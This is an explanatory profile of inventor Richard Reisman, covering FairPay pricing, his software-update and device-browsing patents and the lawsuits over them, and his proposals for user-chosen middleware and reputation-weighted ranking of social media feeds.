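# Richard Reisman: media-technology inventor and advocate of user-controlled social media

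## Who is Richard Reisman, and what was his career in media technology?

Richard Reisman is an American inventor and writer on media technology. He is the founder and president of Teleshuttle Corporation and holds more than 50 patents. He also blogs independently, writes often for the online publication Tech Policy Press, and is a non-resident senior fellow at a think tank, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's profile *Richard Reisman* (2025). In technology policy, he is known mostly for proposing that people who use a social media platform should be able to choose an outside service to decide what the platform shows them. He has since extended the argument to AI agents, programs that perform tasks for a person, which he thinks should serve that person faithfully.

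Four terms recur in his work. A feed is the stream of items that a platform selects and orders for a user. Ranking is that ordering, which matters because people are far more likely to see an item near the top than one further down. Middleware, in Reisman's use, is software or a service that sits between a user and a platform and filters or ranks content for the user. An infomediary (short for "information intermediary") manages a person's data and dealings with online businesses for them. For example, it might hold someone's shopping history and let a retailer see part of it in return for a discount. Reisman worked on an infomediary service years before most people had a social media feed.

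### Early influences and business career

In the preface to his 2016 book on pricing, Reisman recalls his first summer job at Bell Labs, then the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. He writes that he was always interested in how computing and communications could make life better for people. That interest gained focus around 1970 from the work of Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext", Douglas Engelbart, who wanted computers to augment human intellect, and J. C. R. Licklider, who wrote of a symbiosis between people and machines. Reisman calls himself "a bit of a techno-utopian", though a pragmatic one.

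The decades after that are hard to reconstruct. Short biographies of Reisman from Tech Policy Press, the Knight First Amendment Institute and the investor group New York Angels cover his business career in nearly the same sentence as the Foundation for American Innovation, with no employer, client or date: he ran or advised companies large and small, built innovative online services, and has more than 50 patents, which over 200 companies have licensed. A version of the sentence also appears at the end of one of his own journal articles. Reisman probably supplied the wording himself, in which case the five versions count as one source.

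There is little public information about Teleshuttle as a business. New York Angels lists Reisman as Teleshuttle's president and founder but doesn't give a founding year or describe the company's staff or sales. The company's software delivery system and the patents are better documented.

In *Infomediaries links* (2021), notes on what appears to be his own test blog, Reisman writes that he was chief technology officer from 1998 to 2000 of "a kind of infomediary service that had some success". He doesn't name the service, so this claim also rests on his word. The timing is plausible, since he traces the infomediary idea to a 1997 *Harvard Business Review* article, which proposed a trusted agent to manage a person's data and attention and to bargain with businesses over their use and the compensation due. He says infomediaries never reached critical mass in commerce, beyond narrow uses, because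 advertising made so much money.

### FairPay

Reisman's next well-documented project was FairPay, a pricing method for digital services in which customers help set prices and sellers respond to how fairly they do so. He filed a provisional patent application on it in June 2010 and a full one in May 2011. He then wrote *When Selling Digital Content, Let the Customer Set the Price* with Marco Bertini, a marketing scholar at the Esade business school. O'Reilly lists the piece as a *Harvard Business Review* blog post of 18 November 2013. Business Expert Press published the book *FairPay* in September 2016. In a part of the book titled *A Top Management Perspective*, Reisman sums up the 2013 piece as a case for moving the exchange between seller and buyer "from the transactional to the relational".

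The method starts from a familiar weakness of fixed prices. If a newspaper charges every online subscriber the same amount, some readers would have paid more, and others who would have paid a lower price don't subscribe. Reisman (2019), in *FairPay Relationship Pricing*, pictures buyers as a long tail, ordered by what they are willing to pay, with a single price cutting across it. Splitting the service into tiers helps a little, but each tier still has one price. News, music and video add a further difficulty because they are what economists call experience goods, whose worth buyers learn only by using them. Reisman argues in *Worth*, a magazine about wealth and finance, that a buyer who has to pay in advance will pay less to allow for the risk of disappointment.

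FairPay therefore changes both who sets the price and when, in a cycle of three steps:

1. The seller chooses which customers get a FairPay offer, and on what terms, and explains the rules to them at the outset.
2. The customer uses the service for a period, say a month, and afterwards sets the price for that period.
3. The seller records the price, judges whether it was fair, and decides what to offer next.

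Reisman worked out a fuller version of FairPay with Bertini, which Esade summarises in *Using FairPay to shift from isolated transactions to cooperative pricing in ecommerce*. In this version, the company suggests a personalised price and encourages a customer who chooses a different one to explain why. It then updates the customer's fairness rating based on the gap between the suggested price and the price paid, the customer's explanation, the details of the transaction (such as how much the customer used the service) and the customer's past record. A low payment can therefore count as fair if the customer barely opened the app, but may not if they used it heavily.

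The next offer depends on that judgement. Reisman says a customer who priced generously may get a more attractive offer, and one who priced fairly enough gets a similar offer. If the fairness is doubtful, the seller can restrict the offer and issue a warning. If repeated nudges fail, the seller ends the arrangement for that customer, who can still buy at the ordinary set price.

A hypothetical example shows what the seller could gain. An online newspaper charges $12 a month and has three potential readers. Under FairPay, it suggests a price of $12 to each reader after the first month.

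| Reader | Monthly value to the reader | Pays at a fixed $12 | Pays under FairPay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $20 | $12 | $15 |
| Ben | $12 | $12 | $9 |
| Cara | $5 | $0 (does not subscribe) | $4 |
| Total | $37 | $24 | $28 |

Ana has paid more than the suggested price, so the newspaper adds free access to its archive. Ben explains that he was away for a week, his usage record confirms this, and he gets the same offer again. Cara read only a few articles and said so, and the newspaper accepts her $4 and suggests $5 next time. It has collected $4 more than before and gained a reader, and each extra copy of a digital article costs it almost nothing.

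### Would customers pay enough?

Under FairPay, customers name their own price, but a low payment goes on a record, with consequences that Reisman compares to those of a poor credit rating. He says many people first ask whether customers will name a very low price. In the chapter that O'Reilly carries as *Making It Work*, he answers that "buyers who do not pay will not get further offers". He contrasts this with pay-what-you-want pricing, where a customer can pay nothing today and come back tomorrow on the same terms.

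In the illustration, the reply works against a plain freeloader. Suppose Ben pays $2 without giving a reason. The newspaper's monthly revenue falls to $21, and it warns him. He does the same the next month and loses the privilege. From the third month he must pay $12 or go without. The paper is worth $12 to him, so he pays, and monthly revenue rises to $31. Over the three months the newspaper collects $73, compared with $72 at the fixed price, and it stays ahead after that.

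It works less well against moderate underpayment. If Ana also settles on $9, a quarter below the suggestion, the total is $22 a month, less than the $24 the newspaper had before. Nobody has behaved badly enough to be worth expelling. Ana used to pay $12 without thinking about it, and has learned that she doesn't have to. This seems a more serious threat to an established business than freeloading, because the loss comes from its best customers. The seller could press Ana harder, but then the customer's freedom to set the price starts to look nominal.

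Reisman has partial answers. The seller decides who gets the offer, and in *Worth* Reisman advises starting with services that people think deserve support, such as journalism and music, and with customers who seem disposed to be fair. He also suggests starting with deals to keep subscribers who are about to cancel, which is sensible because the newspaper risks little revenue it could otherwise count on. He reads behavioural economics as showing that most people are inclined to pay fairly even when nothing forces them to. He also doubts that subscribers who renew for years without a thought are the windfall sellers assume. They are the least sensitive to price, and perhaps the heaviest users, so a seller might persuade them to pay more. That is possible, but only a trial could settle it.

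The penalty a single seller can impose is mild. Reisman reassures customers that the worst that can happen is a return to the paywall, but a customer who expects to end up there anyway has little reason to pay for the trial months. The patent application *Methods, Apparatus, and Systems for Enabling Feedback-Dependent Transactions* (Reisman, 2011) provides for a stronger sanction. Sellers report each buyer's pricing to a database that other sellers can consult before they make offers, so a reputation for underpaying follows the buyer from one seller to the next. This would make the comparison with credit ratings nearly literal. It would also require sharing a good deal of information about what individuals buy and what they think it is worth, which fits oddly with the infomediary's purpose of managing such data for the customer.

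A related difficulty is that the seller judges what is fair while also being a party to the bargain. In the application, Reisman defines "fairness" as a convenient term for any trait that a seller finds relevant in deciding whether to make an offer, such as predictability, honesty or need. He includes some protection for buyers. The database can hold the buyer's view of a transaction as well as the seller's, and a prospective buyer can look up how a seller has rated other people and whether they thought the ratings were fair. One claim provides for an automatic warning to a buyer who is about to pay more than the prevailing standard. How much these protections would restrain a large seller depends on whether customers can buy elsewhere.

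Some readers will object that nobody wants to think about prices every month. Reisman answers that diners do this whenever they leave a tip, and that a customer with an established reputation could let the price carry over automatically until something changes. The seller has the harder job, because it needs rules for judging thousands of small explanations. Reisman suggests starting with a simple, forgiving rule and refining it later.

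No one seems to have published a trial of FairPay as a whole. The successes Reisman cites come from related practices, mostly in trade between companies. Rolls-Royce charges airlines for jet engines by the hour of use and Michelin charges fleet owners for tyres by the mile, so customers pay according to what they got. He also says, citing the executive who managed the pricing system, that Salesforce sets customised prices for its large accounts according to value. These cases support charging after use, but they provide little evidence about whether consumers will pay fairly when they choose the amount, because an airline cannot decide at the end of the month what an engine hour was worth. Reisman concedes part of this gap, noting that hours and miles track value well for engines and tyres but that the number of stories read is a poor guide to what a newspaper is worth to its reader.

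Esade reports that Reisman and Bertini acknowledged that finding the right balance would take experimentation and that the results might differ from their design. In 2021, eleven years after the first patent filing, Reisman still described his user-based revenue models as not yet proven.

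## What did Reisman invent, and what happened to his patents?

Most of the lawsuits over Reisman's patents concern two patent families, each a group of patents that grew out of one original application. The first family began with an application that Reisman filed on 31 May 1994, and it deals with getting new content and software onto a personal computer with little effort from its owner. The second, later family deals with browsing across several devices at once, such as a phone and a television. Each patent ends with numbered claims, which define what others may not do without permission.

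### The 1994 delivery system

In 1994, a publisher that sold a magazine archive on CD-ROM had no cheap way to keep it current. Mailing another disc was slow and could cost more than the new information was worth. A customer with a modem could dial an online service such as CompuServe, but had to find the right file and couldn't search it together with the disc. *System for automatic unattended electronic information transport* (Reisman, 1997; US 5,694,546), the first patent in the family, proposes a small program called a transporter, which the publisher builds into the product. The customer picks an update from a menu, and the transporter does the rest unattended.

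By 1998 the video rental chain Blockbuster was using Teleshuttle's technology to download monthly updates to its Guide to Movies & Videos, according to Out-Law News' *Download patents used to sue Microsoft and Apple*. The patent's procedure relies on a manifest, a list of the files to send and fetch in one session. Applied to a film guide, it would go roughly like this:

1. The customer asks for the June update. The guide calls the transporter, which looks up the manifest. This lists the June file by name, with its size and the date it should be available.
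2. The transporter checks that the request is valid and that the hard disk has enough room. If the customer is also sending something, such as an order, it compresses that file.
3. It dials the server on a number that the publisher stored in advance, and identifies the customer and the product.
4. It sends the manifest. The server replies with the items it can supply and a reason for each one it can't.
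5. The transporter sends any outgoing files and then receives the June update.
6. The server returns a completed manifest, which records whether each transfer worked and when. If the June file isn't ready, this gives a new date. The transporter hangs up.
7. The transporter unpacks the file, stores it where the guide expects to find it, and hands control back to the guide.

When the customer next looks for a film, the guide searches the new index, then the old one, and combines the results. The customer sees a single guide, although the files stay separate. If the line drops, the transporter can redial automatically. The call lasts only as long as the transfer, which saved money when people paid for time online. The transporter can also automatically fetch each issue on its release date, though Reisman expected that most people would want to confirm first.

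Few of the invention's individual parts were new, and Reisman describes several predecessors in the patent. Xcellenet's RemoteWare, which cost $220 per computer, let a company's central server update software on computers in its branch offices. Counterpoint Publishing sold a daily electronic edition of the Federal Register, the US government's journal of regulations, that came with a modem and communications software. In March 1994, three months before Reisman filed, Microsoft announced a baseball CD-ROM that could fetch daily scores by modem.

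Reisman answered that these products were expensive or tied to a single title or service. He wanted one component that any publisher could put into any product for no more than a few dollars per user. That was a sensible aim in 1994, but it is narrower than the idea of online updating, and some later patents in the family claimed much more.

### Software updates and information channels

The most contested of the later patents is US 6,557,054, *Method and system for distributing updates by presenting directory of software*, which Reisman applied for in April 2000 and received in April 2003. In its first claim, the user's computer lists software that is available for it and not already installed, the user chooses from the list, and a remote computer sends the chosen software. Other claims apply the same steps to updates. For example, if a laptop has an old word processor and a current web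 browser, the list includes the new word processor but not the browser, and the user clicks to install the update.

Almost anyone who has used a computer since has seen a screen like that, which explains why the patent was valuable and why it annoyed people. The first claim in the application as first published, *Method and system for distributing updates*, required a transporter on each user's computer and a service distributing updates for many products, but the first granted claim requires neither.

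US 6,769,009, *Method and system for selecting a personalized set of information channels*, covers a system in which the user picks channels from a list and the software delivers their content. Each channel carries content from at least one server. A reader might combine one newspaper's sports pages, a weather service and a film guide, all from separate publishers. Podcast subscriptions work in much the same way. Reisman's preference for letting users assemble their own set of sources reappears in his later case for middleware.

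### BTG sues Microsoft and Apple

A lone inventor can rarely afford to enforce a patent against a large company. In 1998 Reisman licensed his patents exclusively to BTG, formerly British Technology Group. Out-Law News reports that BTG grew out of a body the UK government set up in 1948 to commercialise publicly funded research, and that it patented interferon and magnetic resonance imaging. By 2004 BTG's Reisman portfolio held six US patents.

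BTG announced two lawsuits on 20 July 2004 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, with Teleshuttle as co-plaintiff. *Microsoft, Apple Sued over Software-Updating Tech* (Hicks, 2004) lists the patents in each. The first suit accused Microsoft and Apple of infringing the software-update patent through their operating systems, and Microsoft of infringing it through Office as well. The second accused Microsoft alone of infringing three other patents in the family. It concerned Active Desktop, a Windows feature that displayed live web content on the desktop, and offline browsing, which saves web pages for reading without a connection. In both suits BTG asked for unspecified damages and an order against further use. The channels patent wasn't involved because the Patent Office didn't grant it until a week later.

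BTG's spokesman, Chris DeFusco, said that talks with Microsoft and Apple had gone on for eight to twelve months. In TechNewsWorld's *Microsoft, Apple Sued by BTG for Patent Infringement*, he explained that a patent owner usually starts with "the clearest case of infringement", where the damages are large enough to justify a lawsuit. He said BTG was also talking to other companies. BTG sued Amazon and Netflix over web tracking as well, using different patents.

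The law firm Finnegan, which represented BTG, says in *BTG International, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp* that it "secured favorable settlements" of BTG's claims. The entry gives two case numbers but no dates or sums, and names only Microsoft as the opponent, so it doesn't establish how the claim against Apple ended. "Favorable" is the firm's own description, and could mean anything from a large payment to a modest one that covered BTG's costs. Microsoft may have settled because it thought the patents were strong, or because paying cost less than a trial.

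### Was online updating an old idea?

The news site Techdirt ridiculed the update patent as soon as BTG sued. Its article *Microsoft, Apple Sued For Patented Online Updates* points out that the application dated from April 2000 and argues that many programs must have updated themselves before then. Lawyers call such earlier work prior art. If a single piece of prior art contains everything in a claim, it "anticipates" the claim and makes it invalid.

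Techdirt had the wrong date. The April 2000 application continued earlier ones, going back through April 1996 to May 1994, and a claim can keep the date of an earlier application that already described what it covers. But the 1996 application was a "continuation-in-part", meaning Reisman added new material. The 1994 text mentions software upgrades and a menu item for fetching a catalogue of updates. If it doesn't also support comparing the catalogue with the software already installed, a claim to that comparison dates only from 1996. Even with the 1996 date, programs from the late 1990s wouldn't count against the claim, and most of Techdirt's readers probably had those programs in mind. A reader pointed out the earlier applications in the comments but still called the patent ridiculous, recalling something similar on the University of Illinois's PLATO system in the 1970s.

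The objection doesn't depend entirely on the date, because RemoteWare was on sale by 1992. Reisman himself wrote that its central server could "survey and update system software and files" on remote machines. That is close to the update patent, but RemoteWare's server mainly controlled the process, whereas in Reisman's first granted claim the user chooses from a list.

Courts took up these questions only after the patents belonged to Intellectual Ventures, a company that buys and licenses patents. In October 2011 it sued the phone maker Motorola Mobility over six patents, two of them Reisman's: the update patent and US 6,658,464, which BTG had earlier asserted against Microsoft. A jury heard the case in early 2014 and couldn't agree on a verdict.

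The judge then decided part of the case herself. In *Intellectual Ventures I, LLC v. Motorola Mobility, LLC* (2014), the US District Court for the District of Delaware held that an earlier patent by an inventor named Ogaki anticipated two claims of the '464 patent. The broader claim covered software that lets a user select content from several independent publishers, retrieves it over a network, stores it, and displays it in a way specific to each publisher. Ogaki's patent describes a vending machine for computer programs. A central computer sends games from various authors to machines around the country, and a customer picks one and tries it on the screen before buying.

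Intellectual Ventures objected that the machine's owner, not the customer, decides which games it holds. The judge answered that the customer still selects a game, and that the claim doesn't require the selection to come before the transfer. A claim that omits the order of events can cover more products, but this can hurt the patent holder if it also covers older technology, in this case a vending machine from the 1980s.

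Two narrower claims, which specified the internet or a non-proprietary protocol, survived. Motorola argued that by 1993 it was obvious to connect such machines over the internet. The judge thought a reasonable jury could disagree, because Ogaki's design used private lines. Reisman's testimony gave Motorola's argument some support, because he agreed that file-transfer systems before his patent let people see a list of files, select some and receive them over a network if they knew where to look.

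The update patent was held invalid in February 2015, for a different reason. In 2014, the Supreme Court had ruled in *Alice v. CLS Bank* that carrying out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer doesn't make it patentable. Under that ruling, a court first asks whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea. If it is, the court then asks whether the claim adds an inventive concept that amounts to significantly more than the idea itself.

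Motorola illustrated the first question with a conversation in a shop. A customer tells a software seller which programs he has, the seller says which have newer versions, the customer picks some, and the seller hands over the disks. Intellectual Ventures replied that the invention scanned the computer automatically and worked on almost any machine. The US District Court for the District of Delaware, in *Intellectual Ventures I, LLC v. Motorola Mobility LLC* (2015), sided with Motorola. It found that the claims described presenting, sending and receiving in general terms without specifying how the software did these things, and that they would tie up the whole field of computerised software updates. The Register (2015) reported the decision a month later, when a jury found for Intellectual Ventures on another of the six patents, which wasn't Reisman's.

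The ruling covered six of the update patent's 376 claims, though the others reproduced by RPX, a patent-risk company, follow much the same pattern. The judge did not find that anyone had offered such updates before Reisman. When Intellectual Ventures noted that Motorola hadn't argued anticipation against this patent at trial, she replied that even a new idea can be abstract. She seemed uneasy about how the law had changed, noting in a footnote that the Patent Office and the appeals court had once considered this sort of internet ingenuity inventive enough.

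Techdirt was right that the patent claimed too much, but the court's reason was different from Techdirt's. Microsoft and Apple could not have relied on *Alice* in 2004 because the Supreme Court didn't decide it until 2014, so the patent was worth more in negotiations then than it would have been in 2015.

### Phones that control televisions

The second family covers coordinated browsing. Someone watching a film on a television might use a phone to pause it, look up an actor, and choose what to play next. The two devices must share a session so that a choice made on the phone takes effect on the television. Two of the patents are titled "Method and Apparatus for Browsing Using Alternative Linkbases". A linkbase is a set of links stored separately from the material it connects, so the same film could have one set of links for film students and another for shoppers.

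Convergent Media Solutions, a New York company with its main office in Dallas, owned these patents by 2015. On 19 May of that year it wrote to Roku, which makes devices for streaming video to televisions, and offered to discuss a licence. It sued Roku on 26 June. Convergent Media Solutions' *Original Complaint for Patent Infringement* (2015) targets Roku's mobile apps, which let a phone or tablet control video on a television.

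Convergent also cited the letter as proof that Roku knew about the patent. Roku sells the equipment, but viewers at home use the phone and television together, so Convergent argued, among other things, that Roku induced its customers to infringe by publishing instructions for the apps. Inducement requires that the defendant knew about the patent.

According to the complaint, Convergent held all substantial rights in the patents. The complaint doesn't mention Reisman, the inventor, so it doesn't show whether he had a stake in the company or shared in its income.

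Convergent sued Netflix on the same day, over five patents. RPX's *Convergent Media Solutions LLC v. Netflix Inc* shows that the case closed on 24 April 2017, after 669 days. In March 2017, the US Patent Office had opened several inter partes reviews of Convergent's patents. In such a review, a challenger asks the Office to cancel claims of a granted patent. The Office opens one only if the challenger seems reasonably likely to defeat at least one claim, so this was a bad sign for Convergent, though not a ruling against it. The reviews ended in May because the parties settled, before the Office had decided whether the claims were valid. Unified Patents, a company that contests patents on behalf of its members, brought a separate challenge, IPR2016-00047.

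### What 200 licensees would show

Reisman's biographies list more than 50 patents and over 200 licensees, and state that the patents are now in the public domain. The number of patents is believable, since the first family alone produced at least eight in the United States and Reisman continued to file. Ownership is harder to trace because the patents passed through several companies. *Providing services from a remote computer system to a user station* (Reisman, 2007), an application published in June 2007, already belonged to a company called TwinTech E.U.

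Even if the figure of 200 licensees is accurate, it may not mean that 200 companies wanted Reisman's patents in particular. Companies such as Intellectual Ventures often license patents in bulk, so a phone maker that licenses a large portfolio to avoid being sued gets Reisman's patents along with the rest. If the biographies count every company that took such a licence, many of the 200 may never have looked closely at his work.

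In the Motorola case, an expert for Intellectual Ventures testified that phone makers had seen the Reisman patents and then taken licences, which he read as a sign that they thought the patents were valid. Motorola replied that these were portfolio licences, and that nobody had shown how much of their value came from the claims in dispute. The US District Court for the District of Delaware didn't need to settle the argument, but in the same opinion it struck down two claims of a patent that those companies had licensed. A company may take a licence because it copied an invention, or because it developed the same thing independently and decided that a fee was cheaper than a lawsuit.

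The public-domain statement fits the first family well. US patents on applications filed since June 1995 generally last 20 years from the earliest application they build on, so the update patent expired around the end of May 2014, before the court ruled against it. The ruling still mattered because an owner can sue over earlier infringement after a patent expires. Patents from the second family would normally last longer, unless their owners gave them up or stopped paying the fees that keep them in force.

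## How did he come to advocate middleware?

Reisman dates his interest in letting people choose their own filters to around 1970, long before his 1994 patent application. He briefly recounts this history in *The Internet Beyond Social Media Thought-Robber Barons* (2021), an essay for Tech Policy Press. Around 1990 he saw a working market for filters in the financial data business. In 2002 and 2003 he designed a system for sifting ideas from a large crowd, which he later adapted to social media, most fully in 2018.

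### From market data to social media

In 1990, traders could take the same stream of prices and choose among competing analytics, programs that pick out and interpret the figures that matter. Reisman's proposal for social media works the same way, with posts in place of prices and ranking services in place of analytics. The comparison is slightly too favorable to social media, because traders soon find out whether their analytics make money, while people scrolling through a free feed have no such test.

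Reisman calls the 2002-3 design "a massively social decision support system for open innovation". Open innovation means looking for ideas outside a company's own staff, and a company that asks thousands of strangers needs help finding the good ideas. In 2021, he recalled that the design had most of the features he was then proposing, which would mean he had worked them out before Facebook opened in 2004. His channels patent and the feedback on sellers in his FairPay application give this account some support, though neither deals with ranking social media posts.

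In his notes for a June 2024 talk, *Middleware Agents for Distributed Control of Internet Services*, Reisman draws on the history of computing. In the 1970s, companies could run everything on a central mainframe or spread the work over smaller minicomputers. Later systems combined the two, with some functions in the centre and others at the edges. He thinks online speech needs a similar mixture, and that middleware can provide it. He points out that people already use such software without thinking about it. A web browser acts on the reader's behalf, and an email program can fetch messages from another company's server.

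He develops these ideas on his blog, Smartly Intertwingled, which he hosts on Teleshuttle's web domain. The Foundation for American Innovation describes the blog's subjects as human-centred digital services and technology policy, and he keeps a separate blog for FairPay. The name Smartly Intertwingled almost certainly alludes to Ted Nelson's remark that "everything is deeply intertwingled", which Reisman likes to quote. He takes it to mean that people belong to many overlapping communities and need to see into several of them at once.

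### Rate the raters and weight the ratings

Reisman's method for filtering good posts from bad ones is to "rate the raters and weight the ratings", so that a person's approval counts for more or less depending on how others judge that person. He rejects both counting every like equally, which he calls mob rule, and leaving the decision to an appointed panel, which he calls expert rule.

Weighting approvals by reputation can rank a less popular post above a more popular one. Suppose one post has approvals from two well-regarded people, with weights of 0.9 and 0.8, and another has approvals from ten poorly regarded people, each with a weight of 0.1. The second post leads by ten to two in a simple count, but the first leads by 1.7 to 1.0 when the approvals are weighted.

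Reisman models the weights on PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's original search engine. PageRank treats a link from one web page to another as a vote, and votes from high-scoring pages count for more. Because each page's score depends on the scores of other pages, a computer starts every page with the same score, then repeatedly recalculates each score from the pages that link to it until the scores settle. On social media, likes, shares and comments would take the place of links.

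In his blog post *Beyond the State of the Art in Social Media (and AI)* (4 July 2025), Reisman writes that reputation varies with the subject, the community and its values, so a single score for each person would be too crude. A cardiologist might have a weight of 0.9 on heart disease and 0.1 on football. He also wants users to control whose judgement counts, so two people could see the same posts in a different order.

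Reisman cites studies by the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand as evidence that a well-designed system can use ordinary people to judge quality nearly as accurately as experts. Those studies used explicit ratings, but he thinks a service could get much the same result with no extra effort from users, by looking at the reputations of the people who like or share a post. This is a bigger step than he suggests, since even careful people sometimes share a post because it is funny or to mock it, rather than to recommend it.

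The method also gives people a reason to cheat. In the illustration, eighteen fake accounts with a weight of 0.1 each would outweigh the two respected raters. Reisman replies that an account's weight should depend on how well a platform has verified the account's identity and how much history it has. He would still allow anonymous accounts, but platforms would label them as anonymous and distinguish people from bots. If a new, unverified account had a weight of 0.001, a cheater would need more than 1,700 of them. Reisman adds in the 2025 post that a good reputation takes a long time to build and is easily lost.

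This makes cheating harder, but it holds back honest newcomers as much as fake ones. A whistleblower with a day-old account would have almost no influence. Reisman also argues that errors cancel out when there are enough signals, but that works only if the errors are independent. In an organised campaign they all lean in the same direction, and the organisers can buy or hijack accounts that already have a good reputation.

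The 2024 talk notes mention a possible defence, TrustRank, a variant of PageRank in which trust spreads from a small set of pages that people have checked by hand. Fake accounts that only endorse each other gain little trust, because no trusted account vouches for them. Someone still has to choose the starting set, and on a single dominant platform that choice would be as contentious as moderation is now. With competing services, a user who disliked one starting set could switch to a service that used a different one.

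### The feed mixer

Reisman expects people to use several ranking services at once, and in the July 2025 post he proposes a "feed mixer" to combine them. He compares it to the console in a recording studio, where an engineer sets the level of each voice and instrument. The services rank posts for particular purposes, such as local news or comedy. The mixer is a layer above them that blends their rankings in proportions the user sets and stores favourite combinations.

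The simplest way to do this is to take a weighted average. In the hypothetical example below, three services have each scored three posts from 0 to 1. The user has saved two settings. "Work" gives 60% of the weight to science, 30% to local news and 10% to comedy, and "relax" gives them 10%, 20% and 70%.

| Post | Science service | Local news service | Comedy service | "Work" score | "Relax" score |
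|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine trial results | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Town council vote | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Dog on a skateboard | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.65 |

Switching one control from "work" to "relax" reverses the order, which moves the vaccine story down without removing it. In most cases, Reisman prefers ranking posts lower to deleting them. He would handle even very objectionable posts by "downranking with extreme prejudice", which keeps them out of feeds but leaves them available to anyone who asks for them directly, unless the law restricts access.

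A real mixer would have to make the scores comparable, because otherwise a service that gave everything 0.9 would outweigh stricter ones. Reisman partly addresses this by suggesting that a rating should include a measure of its strength and of the rater's confidence.

The name is recent, but the 2021 essay already describes users combining several weighted filters, turning them up or down, and switching from a "work" setting to a "relax" one.

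The usual objection to user-controlled feeds is that hardly anyone will bother with them, and even researchers who build such tools and want them to succeed take it seriously. In *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds*, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) describe usability as a major barrier to the adoption of feed controls, so they built a system for the social network Bluesky that lets people adjust the feed while they browse. Princeton researchers built Bonsai, which asks users to describe the feed they want in plain English. Omar El Malki, first author of the Bonsai paper, concedes in Princeton University's *What happens when social media users take back control?* that "not all users are ready to put in the effort".

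Reisman agrees that most people won't manage the details. In 2021 he proposed services that range from highly adjustable to fully preset, and said that a lazy user could pick one default, as people do with search engines. Later he suggested that people could choose by brand. Television viewers choose between CNN, Fox and PBS without reading an editorial policy, and he thinks they could choose a *New York Times* feed or a local library's feed just as easily. In a January 2025 draft on the subject, he suggests that the *Times* could rank posts using its subscribers' reactions, its editors' judgement, or a mixture that the reader sets.

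Branding does make the choice simpler, but choosing a feed differs from choosing a television channel in two ways. Viewers know CNN from the programmes it makes, while a *Times* feed would mostly rank posts by strangers, which takes a different skill. Television viewers also have to pick a channel before they see anything, whereas a social media app opens on the platform's own feed, so users have something to read without choosing. Middleware could therefore work very well for the people who choose it without changing what most users see.

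### Similar proposals by others

Several people reached much the same conclusion independently, and Reisman credits them at length. In 2015, Mike Masnick argued for "protocols, not platforms" on Techdirt, which had ridiculed Reisman's update patent eleven years earlier. Masnick expanded the argument in a 2019 paper. He wants social media to work more like email, with open technical rules that let anyone build any part of the system, including the filters.

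Computer scientist Stephen Wolfram proposed two narrower ideas to a US Senate subcommittee in June 2019. In one, the platform reduces each post to a list of numbers describing its content, and an outside "final ranking provider" uses those numbers to rank the posts. In the other, a "constraint provider" supplies rules that the platform's own algorithm must follow, such as allowing no more than a tenth of a feed to come from one source.

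The political scientist Francis Fukuyama led the Stanford working group that popularised the word "middleware" in this debate in 2020. The group wanted outside companies to filter content inside the existing platforms, through interfaces the platforms would have to provide. It suggested that platforms could share revenue with these companies. Reisman calls an article in *Foreign Affairs* by Fukuyama, Barak Richman and Ashish Goel the first wide publication of the concept.

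Reisman's 2018 writing came before Wolfram's testimony and the Stanford report, but after Masnick's first article. The basic idea had also appeared in the press by then. *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2016 Quartz article when it describes users subscribing to feeds from different news outlets and commentators. Reisman therefore has a good claim to have thought of middleware independently, though his claim to have been the first to propose it publicly is weak. On the technical disagreement, he expects the Stanford and Wolfram approach to be easier to achieve soon, and would move towards Masnick's open protocols in stages. His more distinctive contribution is the reputation system, because the others say more about who should run the filters than about how a filter should recognise quality.

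### From essays to policy work

On 7 October 2021, six months after the essay, Reisman moderated a discussion with Fukuyama and two other scholars. It was the opening session of Reconciling Social Media and Democracy, a symposium held by Tech Policy Press. The three scholars had recently debated Fukuyama's proposal in the *Journal of Democracy*.

In a draft account from four days later, which he kept with *Infomediaries links*, Reisman recalls telling the audience that separating the filters from the platforms was an urgent first step and that fuller decentralisation was a likely long-term direction. He reports general agreement that power should shift away from the platforms and that the government needed a new expert agency to oversee them. Some speakers doubted that independent filters would do enough about harmful content or echo chambers. People also worried about privacy, since a filtering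 service might need sensitive data about its users, and this concern led Reisman to return to the idea of the infomediary.

According to the biography in Reisman's 2024 talk notes, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, cited his work in *Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation*, its 2022 report to Congress. Reisman doesn't identify the work or the point it supported. Such a citation means that someone at the agency found his writing useful, but not that the agency adopted his proposal.

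He was a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation by April 2024, according to the author's note in *New Logics for Governing Human Discourse in the Online Era*, his policy brief for the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada. That month, the foundation and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center held a one-day meeting on middleware with technologists, entrepreneurs, activists and academics. The meeting led to the report by Hogg and colleagues, published that December.

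Luke Hogg of the foundation and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University edited the report. Its seven contributors include Reisman, Fukuyama and Daphne Keller, who works on platform regulation at Stanford. They set out to answer questions that the 2020 Stanford paper left open, such as what middleware should do, how its providers would make money and what governments should change. They expect people to combine several providers. One could fact-check posts, another supply an alternative Facebook feed, and a third adjust Amazon's search results to favour sustainable products made in the buyer's country.

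The report distinguishes curation, which promotes wanted material, from moderation, which restricts unwanted material. The contributors argue that a single global set of moderation rules suits nobody when communities disagree about lawful nudity, insults or gore. They acknowledge that middleware could deepen polarisation, help harassers, expose private data or weaken action against illegal content. It also depends on platforms allowing it, which most large ones have not done. X, formerly Twitter, had become less open. The contributors see better prospects on newer networks such as Bluesky, where users can already subscribe to feeds built by other people.

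The contributors present the text as their joint view, so the footnotes are the best guide to what came from Reisman. The footnotes cite the April 2021 essay for "freedom of impression", his term for a person's freedom to choose what to hear and read. They cite an October 2024 post on Smartly Intertwingled and a 2022 article by Reisman and Chris Riley for the idea of handing curation to a trusted brand. The article is about delegation, in which a user authorises an outside service to act for them on a platform.

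He may also have influenced the report's treatment of reputation and trust, which the introduction lists as a topic alongside curation and moderation. Two months earlier, Reisman had argued in *Three Pillars of Human Discourse*, published by Tech Policy Press, that the 2020 proposal was right to give users more control but that middleware could also help people judge whom to trust. Other contributors may also have wanted the subject included, and because the report was jointly written, it is impossible to tell who added it.

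## What has he argued about platforms and AI?

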